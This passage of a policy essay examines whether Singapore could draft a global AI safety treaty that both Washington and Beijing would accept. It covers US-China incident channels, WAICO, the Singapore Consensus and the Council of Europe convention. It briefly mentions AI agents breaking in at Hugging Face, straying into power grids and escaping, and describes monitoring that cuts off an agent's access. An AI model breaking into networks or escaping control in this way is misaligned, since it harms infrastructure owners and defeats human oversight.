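A Chinese official, Wang Yingkang, spoke at the same Singapore conference as Cairncross and called for a fair and reasonable system of global AI governance, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *网安与AI治理路线不同 美重伙伴合作 联合国中国倡全球协调*. He offered to share information and warnings about AI agents with other countries. Cairncross also wanted governments to share intelligence on cyber threats in real time, but only with partners they trusted.

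Wong's incident-reporting pilot, with its small groups of willing countries, is closer to what Washington prefers, and Balakrishnan's convention is closer to what Beijing prefers. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital technology, told the conference that ad hoc arrangements were not enough for reporting incidents. Singapore could try to satisfy Washington, Beijing and Gill by running the pilot first and later offering the pilot's reporting categories to the UN.

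Beijing has alternatives to a process led by Singapore. In July 2026, it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), based in Shanghai, with 29 founding members. The Straits Times' *Singapore considering invitation to join China-led AI bloc* (2026) reports that WAICO aims to coordinate development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to help developing countries build up their AI. Singapore had already joined Pax Silica, an American-led group on AI supply chains, and in September was still considering an invitation to join WAICO. Washington and Beijing were each reportedly pressing other countries to choose their side.

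WAICO lets China discuss AI rules among governments that have already accepted its leadership. China would need a broker like Singapore mainly for an agreement that included the United States and its allies.

### The two powers talk directly

The United States and China have also begun to discuss AI risks without a broker. When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The two governments gave similar accounts of the outcome, though the White House used the term "SI", for super intelligence.

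The channel could be useful in a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face. If an American company's AI agents accidentally entered a Chinese power grid, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it was unclear how either government would reassure the other. But Stephen Wu, an investor, pointed out that much would depend on who answered the calls and how the two sides defined an incident, a problem Wong's pilot would also face from the start.

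Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Afterwards, he said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. China's state news agency gave a less specific account, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), in which Xi said the countries should work together to keep AI "under human control". Bessent's version may therefore not be wording that both governments agreed on.

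Testing before release, incident reporting and human control were all in Balakrishnan's speech too. Both powers are evidently willing to discuss the subjects a Singaporean draft would cover. So far they have agreed to talk and exchange information, but neither has accepted a duty that anyone else could enforce. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, said an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future", The Straits Times reports.

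The direct talks leave Singapore with a narrower role. The two powers don't need it to carry messages, but other countries need a way to influence rules that will affect them. Balakrishnan said on 15 October that "a handful of powerful states" and big technology companies must not monopolise the rules, according to The Straits Times' *Rules governing tech can’t be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*. Washington and Beijing might welcome that demand less than a rule on testing, because it would give other governments a say in what the two had settled.

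### Other reasons to accept Singapore

Singapore was a trusted venue before it published its first AI framework in 2019. It hosted the first meeting between the leaders of China and Taiwan since 1949 in 2015, and Trump's first summit with Kim Jong Un of North Korea in 2018. Whatever made it acceptable for those meetings, such as good security and decent relations with both sides, probably still helps it today.

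Cyber Week is the nearest equivalent for AI. The Straits Times' *Tech leaders, govt officials urged to be candid about cybersecurity issues* reported that the organisers expected more than 15,000 people from 90 countries and regions, including American and Chinese officials and leaders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. But guests at a conference have to agree on much less than treaty negotiators do. Cairncross and Wang each set out their government's position, and neither had to accept the other's wording.

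Singapore also has regular working contacts with both powers, including a Cyber Dialogue with the United States and a Digital Policy Dialogue with China. These could help a Singaporean chair win the confidences that Tallberg considers so useful, but they don't prevent friction. In November, Singapore's home affairs ministry said American law enforcement had done little to help its investigations into chip sales despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses*.

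It also helps that Singapore has no frontier AI developer, though it has built language models for South-East Asia. If the United States or China drafted the treaty, it would be writing rules for its own companies' competitors, so the other side would suspect that every threshold was set to favour the drafter's companies. Shanmugam, the national security minister, said in October that for cyber defence Singapore mainly needed to be able to evaluate and adapt the best models, according to CNA's *New Singapore cybersecurity strategy to tap 'best available' AI models*.

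Singapore's lack of a frontier developer doesn't explain why anyone would choose it over, say, Uruguay, because most countries don't have one either. Singapore also has its own interests at stake, because it depends on access to foreign models and chips.

Even fewer countries have the technical competence to draft such a treaty. Someone drafting a clause on testing, for example, needs to know what a test can measure. Gill urged every country to build a minimum safety infrastructure and named Singapore's AI Safety Institute as an example to follow. The institute tests for risks such as cyber-attacks and data leaks, and checks whether a model's safeguards still work in languages other than English. But Gill was speaking for the UN, and neither Washington nor Beijing has said that it values Singapore for its technical competence.

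These explanations can all be partly true, and light-touch rules may also help, but they aren't enough by themselves. Japan's 2025 AI law, for example, mainly promotes the technology and contains no penalties, but Beijing would be unlikely to accept Japan as a neutral broker because it is a close American ally.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore's clearest success in bringing American and Chinese experts together is the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities. It came out of a conference on 26 April 2025 and had more than 100 contributors from 11 countries. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI took part, along with academics from American universities, Tsinghua University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. People from several governments' AI safety institutes also attended.

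The participants sorted research into three areas:

- **Assessment:** how to measure what an AI system can do and how much harm it might cause.
- **Development:** how to design and train a system so that it reliably does what people intend.
- **Control:** how to monitor a system in use and step in when it misbehaves.

For an AI agent that manages a company's computer network, assessment would include testing whether it could break into other networks. Development would include training it not to try, and control would include software that detected any attempt and cut off the agent's access. With all three in place, one layer of protection may catch what another has missed.

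The participants didn't have to decide whether governments should require any of this or what should happen to a model that failed a test, which made agreement much easier. Someone who wants to halt frontier AI and someone who opposes any new law can both support research into better tests. The document also identifies work that competitors could share because all of them would benefit, much as rival aircraft makers share safety information.

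Suppose the conference had tried to agree on one sentence saying that no company may release a model that fails an independent test. Company staff would probably have needed their employers' approval, and officials their governments'. Someone would have asked who chose the tester and whether Chinese evaluators could examine American models. Some participants might have personally agreed with the sentence but been unable to sign it.

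For the same reason, the Consensus is weak evidence about what governments would accept. Researchers from Tsinghua and OpenAI can't commit China or the United States to anything. American scientists agreed with Chinese ones about research just two months after the US government had refused to sign even a voluntary, general statement at an AI summit in Paris.

The timing and the narrow subject seem enough to explain the turnout. ICLR, one of the main international machine learning conferences, was taking place in Singapore that same week, so many of the researchers were already in the city. Singapore's domestic policy may also have made the companies more comfortable about attending.

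Scientists working this way could still make a treaty more precise. For example, they could propose a common method for testing whether a model can attack a power grid, and diplomats could put it in an annex. Governments would then have to negotiate whether to make the test compulsory.

### A European drafter faced the same American objection

If Singapore's outlook limits how strong a treaty can be, a drafter with a stricter outlook should get a stronger text from the same powers. The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation with 46 member countries that is separate from the European Union, is a good comparison because it usually works through binding treaties. In 2024, it adopted a Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law. The United States and other non-members, such as Canada, Israel and Japan, took part in the talks, but China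 did not.

An early draft of the treaty applied to both public bodies and private companies. According to press reports at the time, the United States led a push, supported by Britain, Canada and others, to make the treaty cover only public bodies by default. Under that proposal, each country could choose whether to extend the duties to its companies. The European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, wanted the treaty to keep covering companies.

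The final version of the clause, Article 3, is a compromise. The treaty's obligations apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose, and must declare whether it will do so by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration later.

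If a welfare office and a private bank used the same AI system to assess applicants, a party to the convention would have to apply the convention's rules, such as those on transparency and remedies, to the welfare office. For the bank, it could instead declare that its existing consumer law was an appropriate measure. It could not declare that it would do nothing, but the convention gives no court the power to rule that its measures are too weak. The parties report to a conference of their own representatives.

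The treaty also largely exempts research on AI systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A treaty on frontier models with the same exemption would leave out much of the pre-deployment testing period.

The article on companies is therefore binding but imprecise, and the pressure to loosen it came mainly from the country that a strict article would have hurt most. A Singaporean drafter would face much the same limit as the European rights organisation did. Those talks took place under Joe Biden, whose administration was more favourable to AI regulation than Trump's, so a drafter today would probably get less from Washington.

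The comparison is imperfect. The negotiating committee's chair, Thomas Schneider, came from Switzerland, which had no general AI law and was therefore closer to Singapore's approach than to the EU's. The United States also had no vote when the organisation's ministers adopted the treaty. The Europeans could have kept companies fully covered and risked Washington staying out, but they preferred wider membership, as a Singaporean drafter might.

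### Do the two powers prefer light-touch hosts?

The Council of Europe treaty is one of several recent texts on AI that the United States or China had the chance to sign.

| Text | Who led it | Legal form | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration on AI safety (2023) | Britain | Voluntary | Signed | Signed |
| Council of Europe convention (2024) | Council of Europe | Binding | Signed | Took no part |
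| Seoul blueprint on military AI (2024) | South Korea, with Singapore and three others | Voluntary | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| Paris AI summit statement (2025) | France, with India | Voluntary | Refused | Signed |
| Call for Control (2026) | Finland and Norway | Voluntary | Did not sign | Did not sign |

The change of president fits the American record better than the light-touch argument does. The United States joined all three texts under Biden and neither of the two under Trump. The light-touch argument has some apparent support, because the United States signed in Britain, which had no general AI law, and refused in France, which is subject to the EU's. But it also signed the Council of Europe's binding treaty.

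China signed one text from a host with light-touch AI rules and one from a host with strict rules. It did not join the Seoul blueprint, even though the text was voluntary and Singapore was a co-host. Its reasons probably had more to do with military AI than with Singapore, but the case shows that a voluntary text and a Singaporean role are not always enough for Beijing.

Five texts are a small sample, and they differ in subject as well as host. Still, they give little reason to think that Washington or Beijing decides what to sign based on the host's domestic AI rules.

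### Has the September turn cost Singapore anything?

Singapore signed the Call for Control and raised the idea of a convention within a week. By early December 2026, neither Washington nor Beijing appeared to have responded publicly to the idea. There is no clear sign that either has treated Singapore worse because of it.

The American chip rules of November dealt with smuggling and covered four other countries as well, so they don't appear to be a punishment of Singapore. Helberg's praise two weeks later was about data centres and export controls, so it isn't an endorsement of Singapore's position on AI safety. Asianet Newsable's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reported that on 15 November Singapore was one of ten countries to sign a Pax Silica declaration on protecting sensitive technology. If that report is right, Washington still counted Singapore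 as a partner eight weeks after the Call.

There is less evidence about China. It invited Singapore to join WAICO before the Call, so the invitation isn't evidence of how Beijing reacted to the Call. China did send an official to speak in Singapore in October.

Perhaps neither power saw much to object to. The Call was voluntary and had about 20 other signatories, and neither government needed to worry about mandatory testing because each will decide for itself whether to require it. The American accord already includes outside evaluators, and Bessent wanted to discuss testing with China. Washington and Beijing might react more sharply if Singapore asked the General Assembly to open negotiations on a binding treaty.

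Singapore's ministers seem to present the idea carefully. Three days after the Call, the junior minister Tan Kiat How told a forum that promotes ties between Singapore and China, "The point is not to make every country regulate AI in the same way", according to The Straits Times' *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting* (2026). He also made a fairly demanding suggestion, that countries should agree on when a model's abilities require extra safeguards, such as limits on who can use its dangerous capabilities.

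Tan's approach separates domestic regulation from a few shared duties, and a treaty could do the same. But if ministers believe that their reputation for light regulation keeps Washington and Beijing willing to talk, they may not propose binding duties, even ones that both powers would have accepted. Asking for a binding agreement on one narrow subject, such as warning other governments about escaped AI agents, would be a fairly low-risk way to test that belief.
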